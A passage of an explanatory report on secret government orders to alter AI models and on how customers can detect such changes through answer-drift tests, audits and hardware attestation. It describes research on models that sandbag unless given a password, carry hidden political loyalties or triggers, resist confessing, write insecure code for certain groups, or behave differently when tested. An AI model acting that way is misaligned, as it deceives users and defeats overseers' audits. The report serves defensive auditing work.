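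Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month. It said in a statement that it was "deeply disappointed" and would never build a backdoor, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The withdrawal avoided weakening the feature for the rest of the world, but it also gave the British authorities part of what they reportedly wanted. When the setting is off, Apple holds the keys to those data and can hand the data over if it receives a valid legal request.

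Apple could announce the change but not the reason. UK law bars a company that receives a notice, and anyone who works for it, from disclosing "the existence or contents of the notice" without the Home Secretary's permission. The government enforces this through the civil courts. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and named the parties.

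In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, dates the second order to July and says it applied only to Apple's UK customers. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

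In February 2026, Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office, when asked about the notice, could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any information (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had barred the company from discussing the matter further with Congress.

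On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would help hostile actors. The tribunal found that confirmation would do little or no damage because so much was already public, including press reports that appeared to come from official briefings. It has yet to decide how much of the notice can be made public. A hearing on the substance should take place in the first half of 2027. Until then the notice stands, and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

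Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own case before the tribunal, describes these notices as secret orders that make companies change their services. The ruling helps anyone who wants to challenge them, but it came only after a leak, a visible change to a famous product and a quarrel between two governments. A vendor that quietly added a classifier might never attract that attention, and the government would then have a much stronger argument for secrecy.

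### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 also provides for technical capability notices, but with a limit that the British provisions lack. Section 317ZG bars the authorities from making a communications provider build in a "systemic weakness or systemic vulnerability" (Australian Parliament, 2025). Other sections deal with whether a notice is reasonable and proportionate, and section 317ZH sets further general limits.

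The ban would help against an order to weaken the security of a model that everyone uses, but it is less useful against an order for a conditional change. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes a weakness that a provider selectively introduces into technology connected with a particular person. A change that affected only one customer's account might therefore be lawful. It is also doubtful that a slanted answer counts as a "weakness", because Parliament was thinking about encryption and security.

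Under the Act, agencies can ask for help that includes modifying the characteristics of a service and concealing covert work. This comes closer to a power over a model's behaviour than anything in the British rules on capability notices, though the purpose must still be one such as investigating serious crime or protecting national security. The Act also covers electronic services with users in Australia, a description that an AI vendor with Australian customers appears to fit more easily than the British one. This is a reading of the text, as no court has ruled on an AI model. A vendor that disclosed a notice without authority could be committing a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

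The Australian government is planning a law for frontier AI. It announced the plan on 10 November, the day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Vendors would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond to updated standards. A regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The duty to respond to updated standards could lead to changes in models already on sale, but there is no draft bill yet, so it is too early to say who could order a change or whether vendors could talk about it.

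### Planning for a secret order

A company can prepare for a published rule, even one it dislikes. Before buying a Chinese model, it can read the list of prohibited content and test the model on the subjects that matter to its work. If the European Commission asks for a mitigation, the vendor can explain what it has changed and give customers time to adjust. Some customers will decide, probably correctly, that the restricted subjects never come up in their work.

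None of this works when the vendor must keep the order secret. A British vendor that has received a notice cannot say so, even if the insurer asks whether the government has made it alter the model, so the absence of an announcement proves nothing. The insurer also learns little from a refusal to comment, because a careful vendor would give every customer the same reply whether or not it had received a notice.

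The British gag covers the notice but not necessarily its effects. A vendor might still be able to issue a new model name or record an unexplained change in its changelog, much as Apple announced its withdrawal without giving the cause. But a capability notice can also include obligations about disclosing information, which might rule out even that. The insurer would then have to compare the model's current answers with those from before the order, which is possible only if the insurer has kept the earlier answers.

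## Detecting a change by testing a model's answers

Comparing answers takes only ordinary access to a model, so the insurer can do it even if the vendor isn't free to discuss the change. But a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Vendors usually have it pick each next word at random from the more likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, which removes this randomness, answers can vary slightly because the exact results of the calculation depend on which other requests the machine is handling. The insurer therefore has to work out whether a difference is bigger than this ordinary variation.

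### Recording a baseline

The insurer starts with prompts from its own work, such as about a thousand past claim letters with the names removed. It sends them to the model with the same instructions and settings it uses for live claims. It stores every answer in full, with the date, the model name, the settings and any notice from the vendor. Then it scores the answers on what matters to the business, for example whether the model refused and whether it identified the right type of claim.

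A few days later it runs the same letters again, before anything is likely to have changed. The differences between the two runs show how much the answers vary without a change to the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, they found that repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

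For later runs, *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language models safely, suggests a simple measure of drift:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes for prompt x in the earlier and later runs, each a category such as "answered", "refused" or "passed to a human". D is the share of prompts whose category changed. If the two baseline runs differ on 3% of letters and a later run differs on 9%, the insurer has about a hundred letters to read. D does not count changes within a category, such as a draft that gives the claimant the wrong deadline, so the insurer also has to check whether the answers are correct.

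Refusals can be hard to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which describes a system for tracking refusals on 421 topics, warns that some models avoid a question without saying so. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers that the scoring software did not count as refusals.

### How many prompts a test needs

A false alarm happens when a test reports a change although nothing has changed. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. The customer chooses the false alarm rate and the power beforehand, and they determine how many prompts to run.

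Say the model refuses 2% of claim letters, and the insurer wants to know if that rate doubles to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts in each sample:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. The insurer would expect about 23 refusals in the baseline. If it got exactly 23, 39 or more refusals in the new sample would count as a change.

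With only 100 letters in each sample, the insurer would have about a one-in-eight chance of noticing the same doubling. Big changes are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes only about 140 letters in each sample.

The formula assumes two independent samples. Using the same letters both times usually makes the test a little more sensitive, because the choice of letters no longer adds to the variation. But asking about 114 letters ten times each is a poor substitute for asking about 1,140 different ones, because a letter that causes one refusal will probably cause several.

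Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An insurer that ran this test every week would get two or three a year from a model that never changed. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would nearly eliminate them, but would require almost 2,500 letters in each sample. The insurer could instead repeat the test after each alarm, but this helps only to a limited extent because both tests use the same baseline. If the baseline happened to contain unusually few refusals, both results would look high against it. A larger baseline reduces this problem, and the insurer only has to collect it once.

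### Comparing whole answers

A count of refusals ignores most of what is in an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. If one model wrote two sets of answers, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do. The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. It then calculates a distance between the sets, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

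MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here, k is the number of matching positions, a and a′ are answers from the old set, b and b′ are answers from the new set, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the same model wrote both sets, the distance should be close to zero.

To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the customer runs a permutation test. The customer mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the test reports a change.

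The method assumes that both sets of answers came from the same prompts and settings. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of change, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking (making a model's text easier to identify later). When researchers had trained a model further on computer code, the test could also usually detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. If a government orders retraining with a narrow aim, the effects might therefore show up in a customer's unrelated work.

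Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a company's hosted version of one of four Meta Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The researchers could run those weights themselves, so they had a trusted copy for comparison. Customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT have no such copy, but they can compare new answers with ones they got earlier from the same API.

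A reseller's customer can also compare the reseller's answers with those from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with services that resell access to models including GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers the researchers sampled.

Matching by position can also exaggerate trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one hosted copy of a Mistral model failed the MMD test every time because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the copy failed 21% of the time.

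### Tracking log probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, and before choosing each one it gives every possible token a probability. A log probability is the natural logarithm of that number, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.6. Some vendors return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These can reveal a change even when the model still chooses the same token, because that token's probability may have changed.

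Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and store the log probabilities. They repeat this several times at each date, because the figures fluctuate, and then calculate:

S = (1/m) × Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens that appeared, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i at the earlier and later dates. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

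The researchers tried the test on small open-weight models they had altered by known amounts. It could detect a single step of further training. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test.

Few vendors make this test possible. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many vendors' models, returned log probabilities. The share could be different for customers who buy directly. Vendors can also change what they allow. In September 2025, OpenAI started rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

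Sending the letter "x" is also unlikely to reveal a new classifier that screens for particular topics, since the letter is unrelated to them. The test is better suited to detecting new weights or hidden instructions.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Some of the same researchers later developed a test that needs only the model's answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and one of the tied tokens then stops appearing.

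To find border inputs, the customer sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as the baseline, and later sends each input three more times.

One border input would not be enough with so few new answers, because if two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance. The method therefore averages the differences over the five prompts. When the researchers monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days, they also counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched an entry in the changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

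The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they chose only cheap endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints because the host hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token the model produced. Customers of any vendor that hides its model's reasoning may have the same problem.

### Tests that need a trusted copy

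A customer with its own copy of the weights can generate new answers for comparison at any time, so it does not need old ones from the vendor. This is possible only with open-weight models.

In the rank-based uniformity test, Zhu and colleagues send each prompt once to the vendor and 100 times to their own copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens were. Then they calculate where the vendor's answer ranks among the 100 local ones:

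r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) ÷ 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that settles ties. If the two models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers collect n ranks, one for each prompt, and use the Cramér–von Mises statistic to check whether they are evenly spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank, and a large ω² means that the ranks bunch together more than chance would explain. A vendor would find this test hard to recognise, because the prompts look like ordinary questions and each arrives only once. The test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but in two of the three models tested it had almost no power to detect the milder of two kinds of quantization.

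Honest vendors also run the same weights with different temperatures, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such differences when testing whether a vendor answers some requests with a cheaper model. They calculate how surprising each answer is to their own copy of the advertised model:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

The surprise of token t, sₜ, is its negative log probability. Hₜ is the average surprise under the copy's probabilities at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. The researchers adjust the temperature in the calculation until the z-scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero, which cancels most shifts that affect every answer. They flag the endpoint if more answers have z-scores above 3 than they would expect from any of 16 to 19 honest setups.

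With 200 requests, the *API-TAIL* test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints less than 7% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests, given the same allowance for honest differences, never detected a change in the two main experiments with short answers. But when the answers were long, the *API-TAIL* test almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform.

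The test might be too tolerant for a customer worried about changes forced by a government. One of the honest setups includes a default hidden instruction, so the test might pass a mild instruction that a government had ordered. The test did detect one company that openly adds its own instructions, in at least 79% of audits.

| Test | What it needs | Can it test a closed model? | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
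| Comparing whole answers | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | Yes, using earlier answers | Under $1 a test |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the vendor | Only if the vendor returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| Border inputs | Prompts on which the model is undecided | Only if the customer can find such prompts | $2.20 a year for hourly tests |
| Rank-based uniformity | A trusted copy | No | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers from the copy |
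| API-TAIL | A trusted copy | No | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus a few minutes of computing |

### How often models change anyway

A customer who keeps testing will probably find a change eventually, because vendors alter their models for many ordinary reasons. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five vendors to decide how much to invest in startups, varying only the founders' names and universities. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under its old name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk by about a fifth. In their documents, vendors promised between zero and six months' notice before a model changed or disappeared. In the two cases Facchini could check, the vendors gave less notice than they had promised.

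Pinned versions can change too. OpenAI's older API returned a code, called a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt to six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes from each name, including 129 from the pinned `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

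Many of these codes may reflect changes that never affect an answer. The log-probability study monitored the same pinned model in the second half of 2025 and found no change in it or in any other OpenAI endpoint it followed. But that was an earlier period, and the test covers only the first token.

An experiment with the same model suggests the opposite. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the model as an evaluator for AI agents that adapt to feedback. The measured link between the evaluator and the agents was strong on average over eight runs in May 2026, and zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation, although a change to a filter or to the serving software could look the same from outside.

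A single overall score can hide changes of this kind. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August, although the model version was pinned, while a closely related component stayed the same. If the insurer tracked only the average quality of its drafts, it could miss a change in how the model treats one type of claim.

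Resellers can also introduce changes. Wu and colleagues looked for these by comparing each reseller's answers with new answers from the official API. A customer that never recorded a baseline can use this method too. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed, and asked each question five times. They then used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of an accuracy gap at least as large as the one they observed if both services were equally accurate.

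In simulations, the test flagged no differences when it compared official answers with other official answers. But when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and closely related model, supplied a quarter of the answers in place of the advertised GPT-6 Astra, only 4% of simulated tests detected the substitution.

Some of the differences they found in real relays changed between rounds. One relay's accuracy on Astra was 18 percentage points below the official API's in the first round and less than one point below it in the second. Another relay went from matching the official API to scoring 25 points below it. Routing or a model update could explain either change. Altered instructions could too, since Claude Opus 5's score in an early trial rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

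### What a positive result means

A positive result shows that something changed, but not what, why or at whose demand. Asking the company may not answer those questions either. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

The timing of a change is also weak evidence that a government was responsible. The log-probability study found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a customer watching ten endpoints would have about an even chance of seeing at least one unrelated change in any given month, including a month when a government threatened a vendor. Timing would be stronger evidence for a vendor whose models rarely change. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which several companies host.

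The pattern of changed answers can narrow down the cause. If the model refuses more often on one subject and behaves as before on others, a new classifier is a likely explanation. A shift across all subjects could come from new weights, settings or hidden instructions. If a reseller's answers change while the official API's stay the same, the reseller or one of its suppliers is probably responsible.

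Customers missed an opportunity to measure the change to Claude Fable 5 this way. A customer who had saved the model's answers to routine coding prompts before the June suspension could have rerun the prompts in July and counted how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked, a figure Anthropic did not publish.

A negative result does not prove that the model is unchanged. A test with 80% power misses one in five changes of the size it was designed to find. It can also miss a change that appears only under certain conditions if the test prompts never meet those conditions.

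### A monitoring routine

The insurer could combine a cheap daily test with a monthly test on its own letters:

1. **Record the baseline before using the model on live claims.** The insurer runs about 1,140 past letters twice and stores the answers. It adds prompts on subjects a government might care about if they come up in its work, such as claims involving war damage or sanctions. If a letter has 1,500 tokens and a reply has 300, one run of the letters costs about $9 at the GPT-4.1 prices that the log-probability study used.
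2. **Run a cheap test every day.** This can use log probabilities if the vendor returns them, or border inputs if it does not. The insurer also saves the model name and any notices that come with live answers.
3. **Repeat the letters every month.** At a 5% false-alarm rate, the refusal test would produce about one false alarm every 20 months. The insurer also repeats the letters when the daily test raises an alarm or the vendor announces a change.
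4. **Add some new letters each time.** *RADE* recommends using both a fixed set and a new one. New letters can reveal problems that the fixed set doesn't cover, but they have no earlier answers, so the insurer can compare only overall rates.
5. **Check an alarm before acting on it.** The insurer first repeats the test without altering its own setup, as Wu and colleagues advise. If the difference remains, it reads the changed answers, checks the changelog, tries another account or region and asks the vendor.
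6. **Keep the original baseline.** If the insurer accepts a change, it records a new baseline but continues to compare against the first one as well. Otherwise the model could drift a little each month and end up far from the one the insurer originally approved.

The tests should go through the same account and supplier as the live claims, at varying times, so that they resemble ordinary work. The insurer needs a contract that allows this. It should also decide beforehand which results would make it stop using the model on live claims, because that decision will be harder once staff rely on the drafts.

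## Changes that ordinary tests miss, and proof of which model ran

The insurer's monthly test works when a change affects many letters. A conditional change, which shows only for certain users, topics or trigger words, might affect one request in 10,000. To have a chance c of meeting it at least once, a tester must send this many random requests:

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Here f is the share of requests that the change affects. With f = 0.0001 and c = 0.95, n is about 30,000. The insurer's 1,140 letters would have an 11% chance of including at least one affected letter.

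Testing 30,000 letters would cost about $240 at the prices used for the monthly test. It would be harder for the insurer to recognise the three or so altered answers among them. If the model refuses 2% of letters anyway, three extra refusals would not stand out among 600 ordinary ones. A slanted draft would be even harder to spot, because it might look like a reasonable letter.

Random testing also works only if the condition that triggers the change can occur in the test. If the vendor changes the model only for another company's account, the insurer could send any number of letters and find nothing. A tester who can guess the condition needs far fewer letters. If the model mishandles every claim that mentions one sanctioned country, twenty letters about that country will probably reveal the problem.

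### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, a US security company, guessed well about what to test in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the company's test with 50 programming tasks. The researchers added a few irrelevant words about the client to the model's instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried each task with 121 combinations of such words and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's website or API could not affect the results.

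DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added context. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. A customer would notice those refusals, as they would the political refusals of other Chinese models, but might well miss the flaws in the insecure code and install it.

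In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and in one that they describe in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page. An equivalent site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It favors the explanation that the behavior is a side effect of training the model to satisfy China's content rules. That training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and so to behave badly when their names came up. This would be a case of the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after narrow training. The model might instead have picked up the association from ordinary text, without any special political training.

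Chance could explain part of the result. The model gave 250 answers for each combination of words. If the baseline also came from 250, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would appear by luck about 3% of the time, and with 120 comparisons a few such gaps would turn up in an unbiased model. But luck is a poor explanation for why several of them fell on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. If the political words affected its judgments, that could have created some of the difference.

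The effect is probably real, but its cause is unknown, and nothing in the study suggests that an official asked for it. Because DeepSeek-R1 already behaved this way when it was released, a customer that compared new answers with a baseline would never have been alerted.

The insurer can copy the method by changing one detail in past letters, such as the claimant's country or employer, and comparing the two sets of answers. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 letters in each set. The insurer can also send the same letters from an account that nobody would connect with the company, which would reveal a change aimed at its own account.

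### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors often don't know what to look for. Researchers study this by training a model to have a secret aim and asking people who don't know the aim to find it. In the best-known exercise, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the model tried to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this.

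AI auditors have found the same model harder to audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator identified the model's aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigators. Single investigators tended to fixate on an early theory. Success required tools for examining the model's internal activity and for searching its training data, neither of which a vendor's customers have.

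For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, much like the slant a government might want. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but an ordinary chat API may not allow it. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those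 with the strongest training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might make better use of access to the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested something closer to a vendor giving chosen customers worse answers. Two of its five models did worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 hours of staff time and could inspect the models' internal activity, but they classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models, partly because the opposing team had given those models odd habits as decoys. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

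In that second phase, training on a single correct example did help, restoring the full abilities of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better as a repair than as a test. Only someone who can train the model can use this method.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of conversations where the user held extreme views that would help this politician, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Auditors who could only question the models tried five techniques and found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew who the politician was, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts on the four main models.

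An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found the harmful examples, although it was less precise when they made up only about 3% of the data. Together, the audits suggest that access to the weights helps less than one might expect, and that access to the training data or a good guess about who benefits can matter more. Customers rarely see the training data, but they can guess who benefits by asking which governments have power over the vendor and what those governments would want.

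In all of these audits, the models did not detect which questions were tests. A vendor that recognises test requests can treat them differently, and even tests that look like normal work may miss a change. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no set of test prompts can expose a vendor that has tuned its model to pass them.

### Behaviour that no test can find

A model can have hidden behaviour that no practical test can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans.

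The firm uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. It builds the public key into the model and adds a rule:

h̃(x) = the answer the firm wants, if application x contains a valid signature; otherwise h(x)

Here h is the honest model and h̃ is the altered one. The signature can go in unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. To find even one application on which h and h̃ disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible and that the bank sees only the model's answers. Someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

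Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, including neural networks with a single hidden layer. The firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Even a bank with the weights and the training data could not tell the altered model from one trained without tampering, unless it could solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no program can solve efficiently. This stronger proof does not cover large language models.

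Testers may still be able to find some hidden changes. A signature works as a trigger only if someone with the key includes it in the request. A state could use this to get its own agents' insurance claims approved. It would be much less useful for slanting what the model tells other people about a war, because their questions wouldn't contain the signature. The trigger would have to be something that does appear in those questions, and a tester could think to try it too.

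How the vendor installs the behaviour also affects whether a defender can detect it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered triggers that a model learns only from labelled training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In experiments with language models of seven to nine billion weights, no trigger both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

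Kaneko assumes a defender who has the weights and a supply of examples that trigger the behaviour, and a customer would have neither. The argument also does not cover a vendor that writes the behaviour directly into the weights. The argument is more useful to an auditor investigating a known incident than to the insurer.

### How attestation works

If testing can't find every change, the vendor could instead prove that it changed nothing. Its word is not enough, even with its signature on it, because the vendor is the party the customer is checking. With attestation, the signature comes from hardware that the vendor is unable to make lie, at least in principle. It works like this:

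1. The vendor publishes a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and altering a single weight produces a completely different string.
2. The vendor loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. As it starts up, the environment calculates hashes of the software and weights inside it.
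3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and that number, using a key that traces back to the chip maker. The number stops the vendor from sending an old report again.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It then compares the hashes with the ones it saved when it first tested the model.

A report on the model alone doesn't prove that this model wrote a particular answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) deals with this by signing twice. In simplified form:

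σ₁ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

σ₂ = Sign(Hash(request, σ₁, answer), nonce)

The nonce is the random number. The second signature ties one request and its answer to the weights identified in the first signature. Getting a signature from the hardware is slow, so the system hashes the weights only once, at startup, and can cover many results with one signature.

The protected hardware is already practical. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran a small Llama model on two kinds of protected processor, ordinary server chips and NVIDIA's H100 AI chip, and concluded that such hardware was the only practical way to protect a hosted language model. The server chips were cheaper than the H100 in some conditions.

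Attestation reveals a change to a model's weights even if the change affects few answers. The customer doesn't have to receive an altered answer or recognise it, because new weights would change the report on every answer.

### Covering the whole served model

In July, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed the change. The report has to cover the whole served model and the software that connects its parts.

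The vendor can commit to its instructions while keeping them secret. It adds a long random string to the text before hashing it, so nobody can discover the text by hashing likely guesses. The customer can tell whether the instructions have changed without seeing them.

Separate hashes for each part would be more useful than one for the whole system, because vendors update their serving software frequently. The codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI differed so often, even for pinned versions, that a single hash would probably raise an alarm every few days. With separate hashes, the insurer would know to look for new refusals if only the classifier's hash changed, while a quick test might be enough if only the serving software's did.

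A classifier outside the protected hardware could route a request to a different model, as Fable 5's classifiers do. The insurer's software should therefore reject, or at least set aside, any answer that arrives without a valid report. Search results are harder to cover because a vendor can attest to its list of blocked sites, but not to what the other sites will contain in the future.

Publishing the hashes also protects customers from being singled out. If everyone can see the same list, a vendor can't quietly give one customer a different model, because that customer's report would not match it. The vendor could still write the software everyone gets so that it treats certain accounts differently. An independent auditor would have to read the software behind the hash to rule that out.

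### Who offers attestation

In the spring of 2026, the largest vendors offered customers little proof of which model had run. Ristea and Mavroudis judged that AI did not yet have the key-management system that attestation would need at commercial scale. The most detailed identifier they found from any vendor was OpenAI's system fingerprint, which OpenAI has since marked as deprecated and left out of its newer API. An insurer that bought ordinary access to a leading closed model would have had no hardware report to check.

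Apple and the start-up Tinfoil are exceptions outside that market, but their services don't help a company that depends on Claude or GPT. Apple announced attestation in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI features on its devices. In 2025 Tinfoil was selling access to open-weight models on attested hardware.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that hardware attestation ties a service to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A vendor that runs its models on several kinds of chip could attest to only some of its answers.

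### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the vendor's work. The vendor records the random numbers it used to choose each word, and the auditor runs the same request with the same numbers. Tiny rounding differences between machines will occasionally change a word, so the auditor looks for more disagreement than rounding could cause.

*DiFR* (2025) reliably detected wrongly configured models this way from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output, or about 17 to 33 of the insurer's replies. The result applies to the whole batch, so one altered reply among 30 might not stand out. A more sensitive version also compares the model's internal activity and can detect small changes in precision from as little as one token, but the vendor has to supply extra data.

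*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a way to avoid repeating the full calculation. The vendor commits to the values that pass between the model's layers, and the verifier checks only part of the work. The extra effort was 0.97% of one pass through the model for the vendor and 0.12% for the verifier.

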